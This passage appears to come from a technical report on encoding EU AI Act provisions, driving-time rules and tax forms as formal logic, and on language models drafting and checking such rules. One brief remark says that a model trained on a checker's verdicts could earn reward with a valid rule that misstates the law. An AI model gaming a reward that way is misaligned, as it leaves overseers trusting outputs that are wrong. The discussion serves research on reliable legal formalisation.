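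Dyadic deontic logic avoids this by attaching each duty to a context. The duty to inform the authorities applies when the system doesn't comply, and the duty not to inform them applies when it does. Given the same four statements, Isabelle proved the duty to inform, found a counterexample to the duty not to inform, and did not prove the absurd duty.

The test is sound as logic, but it makes this provision look more difficult than it is. The Act doesn't forbid informing the authorities about a compliant system. Lawniczak inferred that prohibition to complete the usual pattern, and without it the other statements are consistent even in standard deontic logic. The cottage example shows that the problem is real, since there the conflict is in the rules themselves. But an encoder who adds a premise because it seems obvious can create a conflict that isn't in the law.

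Cristani and colleagues write such duties with a reparation operator, ⊗. The formula `O A ⊗ B` means that A is the duty and that B becomes the duty if someone violates A. Their example is homicide in Italian law:

```
⇒ O ¬Death ⊗ BasicPunishment
PoisonousMeans ⇒ O ¬Death ⊗ LifeImprisonment
```

A separate rule sets the basic punishment at 21 years in prison. Both rules apply to a poisoner, so the encoder still needs another rule that replaces the 21 years with life imprisonment. The chain also hides that the duty not to kill falls on everyone, while the duty to punish falls on the state.

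Cristani and colleagues first explain that the program treats A as violated and moves on to B if it can't prove A or if it proves the opposite, but their formal definition requires proof of the opposite. Under the looser version, a company that complied but lost the paperwork would owe the reparation. Before relying on the operator, an encoder should give the software a case with no evidence either way to see which version it uses.

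### Corrective action under the AI Act

Lawniczak and Benzmüller (2025), in *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act*, repeated the work on the final text of the Act. Article 16 requires providers to ensure that their high-risk systems comply. If a provider considers, or has reason to consider, that its system does not conform, Article 20 requires it to correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system immediately, as appropriate. They encoded this pair in dyadic deontic logic, along with a similar duty on importers not to market a system they have reason to doubt. In both cases, they used Isabelle to confirm that the rules were consistent, prove the conclusions that should follow and find counterexamples to those that should not.

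This encoding treats the duty to correct as following from the breach. As the paper itself notes, however, Article 20 depends on what the provider believes or has reason to believe, not on whether the system actually fails to comply. The chain `O Compliant ⊗ CorrectiveAction` would therefore give the wrong duty in two of the four combinations of belief and compliance.

| System complies | Provider has reason to doubt it | Article 16 | Article 20 |
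|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Complied | No duty |
| Yes | Yes | Complied | Must act |
| No | No | Violated | No duty |
| No | Yes | Violated | Must act |

A separate rule, `ReasonToDoubt ⇒ O CorrectiveAction`, handles all four. The evidence for `ReasonToDoubt` would be complaints, test results and incident reports that reached the provider. The program should also return a verdict for each article, because a provider that recalls a faulty system has complied with Article 20 but still violated Article 16.

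Lawniczak and Benzmüller read the whole Act for such features and found obligations, permissions and prohibitions, duties that arise after a breach, duties that bind only certain actors, beliefs, exceptions, vague terms and references to time, often several in one sentence. Their experiments cover the first few. Even encoding who owes a duty was difficult. They tried a logic designed for actions and duties of particular agents, but it appears to have only infinite models, so a tool that checks consistency by building a small finite example could not confirm that the encoding was consistent. They also added agents to dyadic deontic logic in two ways. One variant handled duties that arise after a breach but treated all providers as a single generic agent. The other could distinguish individual providers but struggled with duties that arise after a breach.

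This limits what an encoder can do today with a single logic, though a practical program can often avoid the problem by giving each actor its own atoms, such as `ProviderCorrects` and `ImporterWithholds`. Time is harder to avoid. Article 36 sets out what an authority does when a certification body "no longer" meets its requirements, which involves comparing two moments, and no one can call an action late under Article 20's "immediately" without a starting point.

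## Adding time limits, triggers and scope

An encoder has to specify when a duty starts and ends, who owes it and which version of the law applies. Encoders usually write the timing in temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "within fourteen days" to ordinary logic. A program evaluates the resulting formulas over a log that records which atoms were true at each step.

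| Formula | True if | Example |
|---|---|---|
| always A | A is true now and at every later step | always (RedLight → Stop) |
| eventually A | A is true now or at some later step | eventually Paid |
| A until B | B is true now or at some later step, and A is true at every step before that | ¬Ship until Paid |
| within d days A | A is true now or at some step in the next d days | within 14 days Notify |

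Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, use the first three operators to check whether AI agents follow rules. Their logic measures time only in steps, so if each step is one message, fourteen steps could take a minute or a month. To express a deadline in days, an encoder needs either a logic with the fourth operator or a log with exactly one step per day.

An "until" formula can require more than the rule it encodes. A shop may tell its agent not to ship a product until the customer's payment arrives. The formula `¬Ship until Paid` also requires the payment to arrive eventually. If the customer cancels and never pays, the formula is false even though the agent correctly never shipped. The encoder has to allow for this case by writing `(¬Ship until Paid) or always ¬Ship`.

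### Why "eventually" never fails

An auditor's log covers events only up to a certain point, so Alamdari and colleagues allow three verdicts: satisfied, violated, and not yet decided. The program returns "satisfied" or "violated" only if no later event could change the verdict.

If a company must eventually report an incident and two years of logs contain no report, the verdict is "neither yet", because the company could still report tomorrow. The verdict would be the same after ten years without a report. One of the rules Alamdari and colleagues discuss, that a company must eventually pay every valid invoice, is even less useful to an auditor. No log can prove a violation, because payment may still come, or compliance, because another invoice may arrive and go unpaid.

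The encoder needs a deadline to get a verdict. If the law doesn't set one, it has to come from official guidance, a contract or the owner of the policy, and the formal rule should name whoever chose it. Treating the end of the log as the deadline makes every duty checkable, but it also puts a company in breach for not yet paying an invoice that arrived the day before the audit.

### Article 52(1): two weeks from when?

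Article 52(1) of the AI Act does set a deadline for general-purpose models with systemic risk, a class the Act presumes to include models trained with more than 10^25 operations. The provider must notify the Commission "without delay", and no later than two weeks after the model meets the condition for that class "or it becomes known that it will be met". The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, did not change this wording.

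Suppose that on day 10 a company approves a training plan that will take a model over the threshold, and the model crosses it on day 40. The notice is due by day 24 if the 14-day period starts when the company can foresee the crossing, or by day 54 if it starts at the crossing itself.

Day 24 is the stronger reading. If a provider could always wait until the model crossed the threshold, the words about knowing in advance would have no effect. One of the Act's recitals also explains that training takes considerable planning, so providers can tell before it ends that a model will pass the threshold. The best argument for day 54 is that the notice must include information showing that the model has met the condition, and on day 24 it hasn't. But a provider can still send the plan and its estimate by day 24.

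"Becomes known" is awkward to encode because nobody strictly knows on day 10 what will happen on day 40. For example, the company might run out of money on day 30. The atom should therefore represent something already on record, such as an approved plan whose estimate exceeds the threshold.

An encoder who accepts the day-24 reading might write:

```
always (Foreseen or Crossed → within 14 days Notify)
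```

This catches a provider who misses the day 24 deadline. But `Crossed` becomes true on day 40 and starts a new 14-day period, so a provider that gave notice on day 20 would have to give notice again by day 54, or the program would return "violated". Article 52(1) doesn't require a second notice. The mistake doesn't show up in a test where nobody foresees the crossing, because then there is only one deadline. A tester has to try a case in which the provider foresees the crossing long before it happens.

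The formula gets worse if the encoder treats `Foreseen` as a state that lasts from day 10 to day 40. Each of those days would start its own clock, and the company would have to notify the Commission about every two weeks. `Foreseen` has to be an event on a single day.

The repair is to start the clock only once and to accept a notice that the company has already given:

```
FirstTrigger:  Foreseen or Crossed today, and neither on any earlier day

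always (FirstTrigger → NotifiedEarlier or within 14 days Notify)
```

| Notices sent | Original formula | Repaired formula |
|---|---|---|
| Day 20 | Violated | Complied |
| Days 20 and 50 | Complied | Complied |
| Day 5, as a precaution | Violated | Complied |
| Day 45 | Violated | Violated |
| None | Violated | Violated |

Each model needs its own copy of these atoms. Otherwise, last year's notice about an older model would make `NotifiedEarlier` true for the new one.

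The repaired formula still leaves out "without delay". A provider that has its estimate ready on day 12 and sends the notice on day 24 has met the two-week limit but may still have delayed. As with the six-month minimum for keeping logs, the program can prove a violation but not compliance. It should report that the notice met the two-week limit and have a person judge whether the provider delayed, giving them the dates on which the provider had the estimate and sent the notice. A company can also set its own limit, say five days, and have the program flag any notice that took longer.

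### Article 73: aware of what, and who?

Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities of the member state where they occurred. An incident is serious if the system directly or indirectly leads to harm such as a death, serious damage to health or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must report immediately after establishing a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, subject to an outer time limit.

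| Incident | Outer limit after awareness |
|---|---|
| Widespread infringement, or disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents | 15 days |

These figures are easy to mix up with others. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, also lists five days for cybersecurity breaches, an update every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. None of these is in Article 73, but they match the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. A rule for high-risk systems that included them would flag breaches of duties that don't exist.

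Under the official wording in *Article 73*, the 15-day reporting period starts when "the provider or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware. If a hospital learns on day 1 that a diagnostic system has harmed a patient but tells the provider on day 12, the provider's report is due by day 16 if the hospital's awareness counts, and by day 27 if only the provider's does. The law firm Freshfields, summarising the Commission's draft guidance, counts from the provider's awareness. That makes sense if "where applicable" refers to cases where the deployer must report the incident itself, for example because it can't reach the provider.

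It is also unclear what the provider must be aware of. A complaint about a missed tumour may reach the help desk on day 5, and engineers may confirm on day 18 that the software caused it. Since the definition of a serious incident includes the causal link, the provider could argue that it became aware of one only on day 18. But the outer limit applies "in any event", which suggests that a slow investigation shouldn't postpone it. The deadline is therefore day 20 or day 33, depending on the reading. The log should record both dates, and until an authority settles the point, the program should warn the provider before the earlier one.

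An encoder could turn the words "by derogation" and "notwithstanding" in Article 6(3) into priorities between rules, but doing the same in Article 73 gives a strange result. Article 73's two-day reporting limit applies notwithstanding the 15-day one, and its ten-day limit for deaths applies notwithstanding the two-day one. With those priorities, a provider whose AI system causes a blackout would have two days to report if nobody dies and ten days if somebody does, which lawmakers can hardly have wanted. The encoder doesn't need priorities here, because the deadlines don't contradict each other. If the program applies every deadline whose conditions hold, the provider has to meet the shortest one.

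Regulation 1182/71, the general EU law on time limits, determines how to count a two-day deadline. The day of the event is left out. If a period would end on a weekend or public holiday, it runs to the end of the next working day, and any period of two days or more must include at least two working days. A provider who becomes aware on a Friday therefore has until the end of Tuesday, although the duty to report immediately still applies. A program that simply adds two days to the date would return "violated" on Sunday night. The encoder also has to pick a time zone, because late afternoon on Thursday in California is already Friday in Brussels.

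### After the deadline

A duty to send a notice is fulfilled once the notice is sent, but the accuracy that Article 15 requires must last for the system's whole life, so the two duties need different operators. A duty to do something once uses "within" and can't be breached before the deadline. A duty to maintain something uses "always", or "throughout" for a fixed period, and is breached at the first failure. If an encoder writes the duty to keep logs for six months as `within 6 months LogExists`, a company can satisfy the rule by keeping each log for a single day.

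A missed duty may or may not survive its deadline. If an agent must ask the user before deleting a file and deletes it without asking, there is no point in asking afterwards. A late notice under Article 52(1) is still useful to the Commission, and nothing in the article suggests that missing the deadline releases the provider. The formula for the deadline can't express this, because once it returns "violated" no later event can change the verdict. Alamdari and colleagues had the same problem with their basic monitor and wrote a version that resets after each violation. For a notice, it is simpler to write two rules:

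```
Deadline:    always (FirstTrigger → NotifiedEarlier or within 14 days Notify)
Still owed:  always (FirstTrigger → NotifiedEarlier or eventually Notify)
```

If the company sends nothing by day 24, it has violated the first rule but can still satisfy the second, so the program can report that the notice is late and still due. The second rule can use "eventually" because the first sets the deadline.

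Whether a missed duty counts as a continuing breach can also decide whether an authority can still penalise it. The July amendments gave the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, five years to penalise infringements by the companies whose systems it supervises. The period starts on the day of the infringement or, if the infringement continues, on the day it stops. Suppose one of these companies never files an incident report that was due in January 2028. If the breach happened once, at the deadline, the AI Office loses its power to penalise it in January 2033. If the breach continues, the five years haven't started. The amendments don't specify whether a missed report is a continuing breach, so the program should store the dates of the deadline and any late filing.

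The AI Office can also enforce its decisions with daily penalties of up to 5% of the "average daily income or worldwide annual turnover". If "average daily" covers both nouns, the limit for a company with a turnover of €1 billion is about €137,000 a day. If it covers only income, the limit is €50 million a day. The smaller figure is surely intended, but a program that calculates exposure to fines has to use one of the two readings.

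### What truck drivers' logs show

EU rules on driving time are a good test of such details, because software has checked them for years and authorities issue fines based on the results. Regulation 561/2006 limits how long truck and bus drivers may drive without rest. A tachograph in the cab records their activity.

Drivers may drive for nine hours a day, or ten hours at most twice a week. The regulation defines a week as running from Monday 00:00 to Sunday 24:00. Joosten and Montoya García (2024), in *Le Nozze di Giustizia*, consider a driver who starts on Sunday evening and finishes early on Monday after ten hours of driving. If the driver has already used both of the old week's extensions, the shift is illegal if it belongs to that week and may be legal if it belongs to the new one. The regulation lets drivers count a weekly rest that spans two weeks in either of them, but has no such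 rule for driving. According to Joosten and Montoya García, different tachograph programs allocate such shifts differently, and some let the user pick the allocation that minimises the fine.

A time limit in the same regulation has an end but no start. A driver who takes a shortened weekly rest must make up the missing hours before the end of the third week after it. *When logic lays down the law* (Jespersen, de Almeida Borges and colleagues, 2018) points out that, read literally, this rule would count extra rest taken three years earlier. The atom `NotifiedEarlier` also has no start. This does no harm as long as the atom refers to a single model, but for a yearly duty it would let one early report count forever.

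Making up for a short rest can also leave a later week short, which needs its own compensation, and so on. Joosten and Montoya García note that the legality of one week can therefore depend on what the driver did any number of weeks away. `FirstTrigger` also looks back over the whole history. If a company deletes its logs after the six-month minimum, it may lose the entry showing that the clock started a year ago, and the program would then restart the clock.

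Other problems come from how the recorder divides up time. A two-minute pause between stretches of driving counts as rest. A driver who drives for one minute, stands for two and drives for another, 135 times in a row, spends nine hours in the truck but records only four and a half hours of driving, which is the limit before a compulsory 45-minute break.

Tachographs also record by the second, while the law on driving time counts minutes. A minute between two minutes of driving counts as driving, and any other minute counts as the activity that lasted longest in it, or the latest one in a tie. The result depends on when each minute starts. The law prescribes UTC, the official world time, but the devices used UNIX time, which ignores leap seconds and differed from UTC by 27 seconds. Joosten and Montoya García describe a five-hour pattern of activity that counts entirely as rest on one clock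 and entirely as driving on the other.

Joosten and Montoya García also cite a comparison in which the choice of clock changed recorded driving time by about 8%, so the problem isn't limited to unrealistic driving patterns like these. The Sunday shift is also a realistic example. The AI Act has far fewer numbers than the driving rules, so most of it can't go wrong in this way, but its deadlines can. Jespersen and colleagues object that in such cases programmers, not legislators, decide what is legal.

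### Who is bound, for which system, and where

A rule also needs to specify whom it binds, and this can change over time. Under Article 25, a deployer, importer or distributor becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system, substantially modifies it, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider then stops being the provider of that specific system, though it normally has to help the new provider.

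Suppose a software firm starts selling an emergency triage tool in January 2028, and a hospital substantially modifies its copy on 1 March. On 5 March the firm learns that the hospital's copy harmed a patient on 20 February. The firm was the provider when the harm occurred, but the hospital is the provider now, and Article 73 doesn't specify which one must report. A program that stores one provider per system will choose the hospital, even though it hadn't yet modified the tool when the harm occurred. The encoder should store each role with a start and end date, so that the program can at least detect that the provider changed between the incident and its discovery.

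The high-risk duties don't apply to systems that were on the market before the duties start, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The amendments clarify that the date of the first unit of a "type and model" counts for all later units. If a company sells the first copy of a recruitment tool in November 2027 and another in March 2028, the duties starting in December 2027 apply to neither. A program that checks the date of each sale would wrongly apply the duties to the March copy. If the company updates the tool in June 2028, somebody has to judge whether the design changed significantly, and the program needs a record of which version each customer runs.

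The place matters because providers report an incident to the authorities of the member state where it occurred. If the place is unknown, the Commission's draft guidance uses the deployer's business location, according to Freshfields. Since July, providers of systems that the AI Office supervises, such as many of those built on the provider's own general-purpose model, report to the AI Office instead. If the atom `Reported` is true only when a national authority has received a filing, the program will flag a violation by a provider that correctly reported to the AI Office.

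### Scope as a decision tree

The Future of Life Institute's *How will the EU AI Act affect my AI system?* puts many of these scope conditions into a questionnaire, last updated in July 2025. The institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from technology, asks organisations to complete it once for each AI system and once for each role they have. The answers lead through a decision tree:

1. Which role does the organisation have, and does anyone modify the system in a way that creates a new provider?
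2. Does the system belong to a regulated product or a listed use that makes it high-risk?
3. Is there a link to the EU, such as a sale there or the use of the system's output there?
4. Does an exclusion apply, such as military use or research?
5. Does the system do anything that the Act bans or that requires a notice to people?

This format suits people, who see only the questions that concern them. The July 2025 edition shows how quickly scope goes out of date. A company whose factory robot contains an AI safety component would answer "Machinery" in the list of regulated products. If the law requires an outside body to assess the robot, the questionnaire classifies the system as high-risk and gives the provider the full set of duties. The July 2026 amendments moved machinery to another list, where only a few articles of the AI Act apply directly and the machinery law is to contain the AI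 requirements. The edition also omits two practices that the Act has banned since 2 December 2026, which involve systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. It also describes a duty to ensure that staff have enough AI literacy, which has since been weakened to a duty to take measures that support it.

Machinery appears in two of the questions, so the institute would have to delete it from both and add it to a third. If definitions and conduct had separate rules, an encoder would have to change only one line.

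The questionnaire doesn't ask for a date, so it can't apply the exemption for systems already on the market. It also lists Article 50(1) as applying to every provider whose system interacts directly with people, without asking whether it is obvious to those people that they are dealing with an AI. For screening, wrongly including a rule is better than wrongly leaving one out, because it directs the provider to the article. A program that returned "violated" on the same basis would often be wrong.

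### Which version of the law

A compliance program often has to check old events, and it should apply the rules that were in force at the time. Article 50(2) requires providers to mark AI-generated content so that machines can detect it. For a generator released in September 2026, the duty applied immediately. A generator already on the market before 2 August had until 2 December. An unmarked image that the older generator produced on 30 November is therefore not a violation, but one produced on 3 December is.

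Each formal rule needs a start date, an end date and a condition on when the system came onto the market. When a law changes, the encoder should set the old rule's end date and add a new rule, because an auditor in 2029 may still need the old one to assess an incident from 2027. An encoder can find the changed provisions in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the Act that marks additions in green and deletions in red.

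A rule's own start date isn't always enough to determine when the rule takes effect in practice. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gave August 2026 as the start of the reporting rules in Article 73. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that the amendments leave unchanged any date they don't address, and they don't address this one. But Article 73 binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the classification rules in Article 6 won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. So it seems that nobody has to report under Article 73 yet. A program that checked only Article 73's own date would start flagging violations 16 months too early.

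### Letting a model read the log

Once the rules have dates and scope, a company could give them to a language model together with the log and ask it to find violations. Alamdari and colleagues compared this with a method in which a language model only labels events, by deciding which atoms are true at each step, and temporal logic tracks their order.

Their program does this by rewriting the formula after each step to state what must still happen. If an agent must eventually collect a package and later deliver it, only "eventually deliver" remains once it has collected the package. When a formula becomes false, the program reports the violation and lists the steps that led to it. If the labels are correct, its verdicts of "violated" and "satisfied" are provably correct.

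The researchers had language-model agents deliver packages by truck, cook meals in a text game and carry out a measurement in a simulated science lab, all under rules about the order of events. Some models then judged directly whether the logs broke the rules, with or without examples of violations. Others only labelled the events for the logic program. Small models that labelled events matched or outperformed the largest models that judged directly, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. Giving the judges a correct list of the atoms true at each step didn't reliably help, so their main difficulty was keeping track of the order of events rather than recognising them.

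The comparison somewhat favours the logic program. Alamdari and colleagues used their own program's output, given perfect labels, as the correct answers. The judges read the rules in English, which the researchers had translated into formulas by hand for two of the three settings. If an English rule could be read two ways, a judge would have lost points for choosing the reading that the program didn't use.

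A separate test avoids most of this by using made-up logs, whose lines describe things like a red oval next to a deer. The models had to decide whether one event occurred and another followed later. Smaller models began to make more mistakes when about ten steps separated the events, and they did little better than guessing over longer distances. The strongest models stayed accurate even at 1,000 steps, but with a more complex formula their accuracy also fell as the distance grew. It fell too as the number of rules rose from one to twenty and as each step included more facts. Rewording the rules didn't reliably help.

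These models had no tools, and newer ones will probably do better. But a current model that can run code would most likely write a short script to track the order of events, so code would still do the tracking. The study also tested only the order of events, not deadlines in days. The case for ordinary code is even stronger for deadlines, since checking whether a notice came within 14 days takes one subtraction once somebody has settled which two dates to compare.

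Alamdari and colleagues also used their program to prevent violations. While an agent worked, the program simulated the next three steps several times. If a violation looked likely, it chose the best of five alternative outputs, reminded the agent of the part of the rule still to be fulfilled, or let a more cautious copy of the model act instead. For every model in every setting, at least one of these methods reduced violations, and the agents still did their tasks about as well. For a duty with a deadline, the program can send a reminder without simulating anything, because it can calculate on day 10 that the notice is due by day 24.

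## Drafting formal rules with language models

After settling a provision's readings, exceptions and dates, an encoder still has to write the formulas, which is slow by hand. Language models can draft them much faster, but the time saved depends on how many errors the drafts contain and how many of those software can find without a lawyer's help.

### The usual pipeline

Most drafting systems, including Policy→Tests, go through some version of these steps:

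1. Split the text into short passages.
2. Extract the norms from each passage: who must do what, when, and with what exceptions.
3. Fix a vocabulary of atoms.
4. Write the formal rules with those atoms.
5. Check the rules for syntax errors and contradictions.
6. Send any error messages back to the model, which repairs the rules, and check again.

Horner and colleagues tried the early steps on the complaints chapter of an Australian telecommunications code. The models risked losing details in long passages and, when given short ones, tended to create new atoms for things they had already named. Horner and colleagues decided to split any list with more than two items and keep shorter ones whole.

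Choosing the vocabulary of atoms was the hardest part. The expert's version has one atom, `resolvable15Days`, for a complaint that the supplier can resolve within 15 days. The models wrote variants such as `resolveIn15Days`, `resolvedBy15Days` and `cannotResolveIn15Days` in different passages. A rule engine treats these as unrelated atoms, so a fact recorded under one name triggers no rule that uses another. When Horner and colleagues gave the models a list of earlier atoms, the models reused more of them, but often where they didn't fit. Having one model choose the atoms and another write the rules was no better than a single prompt, and the result barely depended on which model wrote the rules. This suggests that most errors in that setup came from the atoms. An encoder can avoid some of these errors by fixing the list of atoms by hand, which also seemed to help the human encoders in the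 experiment by Witt and colleagues.

Splitting the text also breaks cross-references. One provision lets a supplier close a complaint after complying with clause (c), (d) or (e). The models wrote a suitable atom for "complied with clause (c)", but when they encoded clause (c), they wrote no rule that makes this atom true. The permission is well formed but can never apply. A simple script can find such cases by listing every condition that no rule derives and no record supplies.

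### What the checks can catch

Suppose a model drafts the ban on U-turns at traffic lights and drops a negation:

```
AtTrafficLight ⇒ O UTurn
UTurnSign      ⇒ P UTurn
```

This version requires every driver at a traffic light to make a U-turn. The syntax is correct, every atom has a source, and a solver finds no contradiction, because an act can be both required and permitted. *Improving Symbolic Translation of Language Models for Logical Reasoning* (2026) argues more generally that standard parsers and theorem provers can't detect such errors, because the formulas are grammatical. Other checks can find some of them.

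| Check | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax and types | A function that doesn't exist, or a date where a number belongs | A dropped negation |
| Source of each atom | A condition that nothing can make true | An atom with the wrong definition |
| Conflicts and gaps | Two conflicting rules without a priority | A wrong rule that conflicts with nothing |
| Properties that must always hold | A deadline before the event that starts the clock | A deadline one day too late |
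| Test cases | A wrong verdict in a tested case | A wrong verdict in any other case |
| Comparison by a second model | A missing exception | A misreading that both models share |

Heydari and Leowald (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, propose a pipeline for law that includes most of these checks. A model would translate statutes into an extended version of Catala, a programming language designed for law, and a small checker that doesn't use a language model would accept or reject the result. For German time limits, a solver would search for any input that puts the deadline before the event that triggers it. If no such input exists, the program never sets a deadline before its triggering event. Heydari and Leowald acknowledge that the program may still encode the wrong rule, which they call the "specification gap".

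They have not benchmarked the design. As evidence that the translation is feasible, they cite an experiment in which 88.8% of the Catala code that GPT-4.1 wrote for French tax law was syntactically valid, but this result covers only the first row of the table. They also want to train models on the checker's verdicts, because a model would then be rewarded only for output the checker certifies. A model could still earn most of the reward with a valid rule that misstates the law, unless the accompanying tests and the comparison with the source text catch the error.

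A second model can compare meanings, but it raises false alarms. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026), which looks for mistranslations in collections of formal mathematics problems, recommends starting with syntax checks, which take little compute, then running a language model and having experts review what it flags.

### Four studies with older models

Four studies measured how well models translate rules into logic. Wiles used legal norms, as did Horner and colleagues. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues, 2026) used traffic rules, and *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) used software requirements. Two of the papers appeared in August and September 2026, but newer models have replaced the ones tested in all four studies, so the scores don't measure how well current models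 perform.

| Study | Best or only model | Text | Formal language | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiles | GPT-4, January 2024 | 4 short statements | Input/output logic in Wolfram Language | 3 ran but encoded the wrong norm |
| Horner and colleagues | Several, including o3 and a fine-tuned GPT-4o | 22 passages of the telecommunications code | Defeasible deontic logic | 36 of the expert's 52 rules fully matched |
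| Zin and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | 20 German rules on solid white lines | Prolog | 15 correct |
| Newcomb and Ochoa | GPT-5.2 | 15 software requirements | Temporal logic | 83% correct on the first try |

One of the statements Wiles tested requires people who aren't wearing a tie, or who are blond, to leave the room. GPT-4's code required everyone to leave, because it misused an operator and never evaluated the conditions. Only one of its four test results was wrong, for a woman with a tie who wasn't blond, because the other three people did have to leave. Another statement requires a manager's secretary to write down the manager's duties, but the code never checked whether the person was a manager. GPT-4 had noted next to one test that Dave wasn't a manager and should create no duty, yet the code returned one. The third wrong translation was the satellite rule that ignored altitude.

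Wiles accepted all three at the time. In the first two cases the tests had already exposed the error, but nobody compared the results with the expected answers. A test should therefore store the expected answer in the code and fail automatically when the result differs.

Zin and colleagues used rules from German court decisions about one road marking. Their prompt had the model identify who must do what, describe the road scene, map the rule to logic and then write the code. Describing the scene helped with a rule that drivers must not use the oncoming lane when overtaking, where the code correctly banned only overtaking that used that lane. This method got 15 rules right, against 12 for direct translation and 11 when the input was a restricted form of English. The gain over direct translation could easily be luck, since the longer prompt fixed four of the direct method's errors and added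 one.

All three methods failed on the same three rules. Under one, crossing the line doesn't violate a separate ban on overtaking. Under another, pedestrians can trust that no car will come towards them along the oncoming lane. Neither is an instruction to drivers, which may be why they fit poorly into a program built around bans, duties and permissions. Zin and colleagues also found that rules like "stop until the light turns green" tended to lose their timing, because Prolog has no built-in operators for time. They list as a limitation that the model left "safe distance" as an atom without a number, although this is often the right choice for a vague term.

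About a quarter of the 450 formulas that Newcomb and Ochoa collected were wrong, but only two had a syntax error. The most common problem was a missing part of the requirement, which occurred 32 times. In 23 cases the formula could be true even when somebody had broken the requirement. The lowest score, 17% on average across six models, was for a requirement that allows a manual override except under two conditions. A typical answer, slightly simplified, was:

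```
always (Automatic and ¬Condition1 and ¬Condition2 → OverrideAllowed)
```

This formula allows the override in normal operation but doesn't forbid it under either condition, because an "if, then" formula is true whenever its "if" part is false. The models' formula in effect gives "except" a narrow reading, like the one Allen described for "unless". A monitor for it would never report an override under the forbidden conditions. Reversing the arrow adds the missing ban.

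The models often defined atoms poorly even when they got the formula right. Some used one atom for "connection successful" and another for "connection unsuccessful", so a log could record both as true. GPT-5.2 was the most accurate on the first try but also the least consistent, partly because it wrote equivalent formulas in different forms. Comparing the wording of several drafts would therefore give many false alarms. A solver can instead check whether two formulas over the same atoms are equivalent.

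People make many of the same errors as language models. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) takes the categories of wrong connectives, dropped negations and reversed arrows from an analysis of 604,000 incorrect translations by students.

Experts' reference versions also have gaps. The telecommunications code requires a supplier to explain its escalation process to consumers who are unhappy with the time frames or who ask for urgent treatment. The expert's version in the study by Horner and colleagues left out the request for urgent treatment. Some models included it and lost points for rules that the reference didn't contain.

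### Law and Order: from tax forms to code

The best results so far come from American tax forms. In *Law and Order*, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) turned 26 federal and state forms into more than 10,000 lines of Lean. The forms already consist of numbered cells, so an ordinary script can extract the cells and create an empty function for each. A language model then fills in the functions from the official instructions.

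To find errors, the system runs the program on completed returns from OpenTaxSolver, which is free tax software, and compares every cell with the expected value. If a cell is wrong, the model rewrites only that cell's function, for up to 20 rounds. Han and colleagues then froze the program and tested it on unseen returns written by certified accountants. They compared it with a model filling in the returns itself, a direct translation with no repairs, and "self-debugging", where the model revises the program from the test results without being told which function is faulty.

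The table gives the share of tax year 2025 returns in which every evaluated cell was correct.

| Model | No program, with web search | Direct translation | Self-debugging | Cell-by-cell repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 66% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 (medium effort) | Not reported | 17.5% | 37.5% | 95% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64% | 52.5% | 95% | 85% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 48% | 55% | 92.5% | 72.5% |
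| Kimi K3 | Not reported | 62.5% | 95% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Not reported | 27.5% | 75% | 75% |
| Qwen 3.6 8B | Not reported | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The abstract compares 66% for the best model alone with 100% for the full system. With GPT-6, most of that gain comes from translating the forms into a program, since direct translation already reached 95%. Repair mattered much more for the other models, but Han and colleagues' method was not consistently the best, as both Claude models and Kimi K3 did better with self-debugging.

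The percentages also seem to come from different numbers of returns. The programs' percentages fit a set of 40 and those for models without a program fit a set of 50, although the paper describes a test set of 51. The comparison is therefore approximate, and GPT-6's 95% probably means two wrong returns.

Repair can also damage a correct program. On the forms for 2024, GPT-6's direct translation got every return right, but after self-debugging it got only 86.3% right. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 92.2% to 76.5%. An encoder should keep every version and accept a repair only if all the earlier tests still pass. Small errors can also have large effects. GPT-5.5's repaired program for 2024 computed 91.4% of the cells correctly but only 35.3% of the returns, mainly because an error in the refund cell made every return with a refund wrong.

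### Why tax forms are a favourable case

Tax forms are much easier to encode than most law because the tax authority has already interpreted the statute. It publishes instructions for ordinary taxpayers on which numbers to add, compare or look up, and each year's edition is largely self-contained. Anyone encoding Article 15 of the AI Act has to interpret the text first.

Most cells also hold a number or a tick, so a wrong result can be traced to a particular line, whereas a legal verdict such as "violated" doesn't show which of ten conditions went wrong. Finally, there were expert answers to test against. There is no comparable collection of AI systems with agreed verdicts on Article 15, and two lawyers trying to write one might disagree.

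Han and colleagues claim only that the program agrees with the test returns, not that it is equivalent to the forms for every possible taxpayer. For example, the deduction for state and local taxes is limited to $40,000 for most taxpayers. Above an income of $500,000, the limit falls by 30 cents for each extra dollar, but never below $10,000, so at an income of $550,000 it is $25,000. If nobody in the test set earns more than $500,000, a program that omits this reduction can still pass every test.

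A branch is one of the alternative paths through a program. The returns used for repair tested about 93% to 95% of the cells but only 44% of the branches. The accountants' returns tested about 73% of the branches, so even a perfect score on those returns leaves more than a quarter of the branches untested.

Han and colleagues therefore sampled 50 cells and had Claude Code, a coding agent, try to prove in Lean that Opus 5.5's version always gives the same result as the reference version. It succeeded for 43 cells and, for each of the other seven, found an input on which the two versions differ. Opus 5.5 was wrong in six of these. In one, its code looked for the label `SpouseDOB` instead of `SpouseDOB:`, so it never gave couples in Virginia the exemption for a spouse aged 65 or over. In the seventh, the reference was wrong. It gave some widowed taxpayers $400,000 where the instructions allow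 $200,000.

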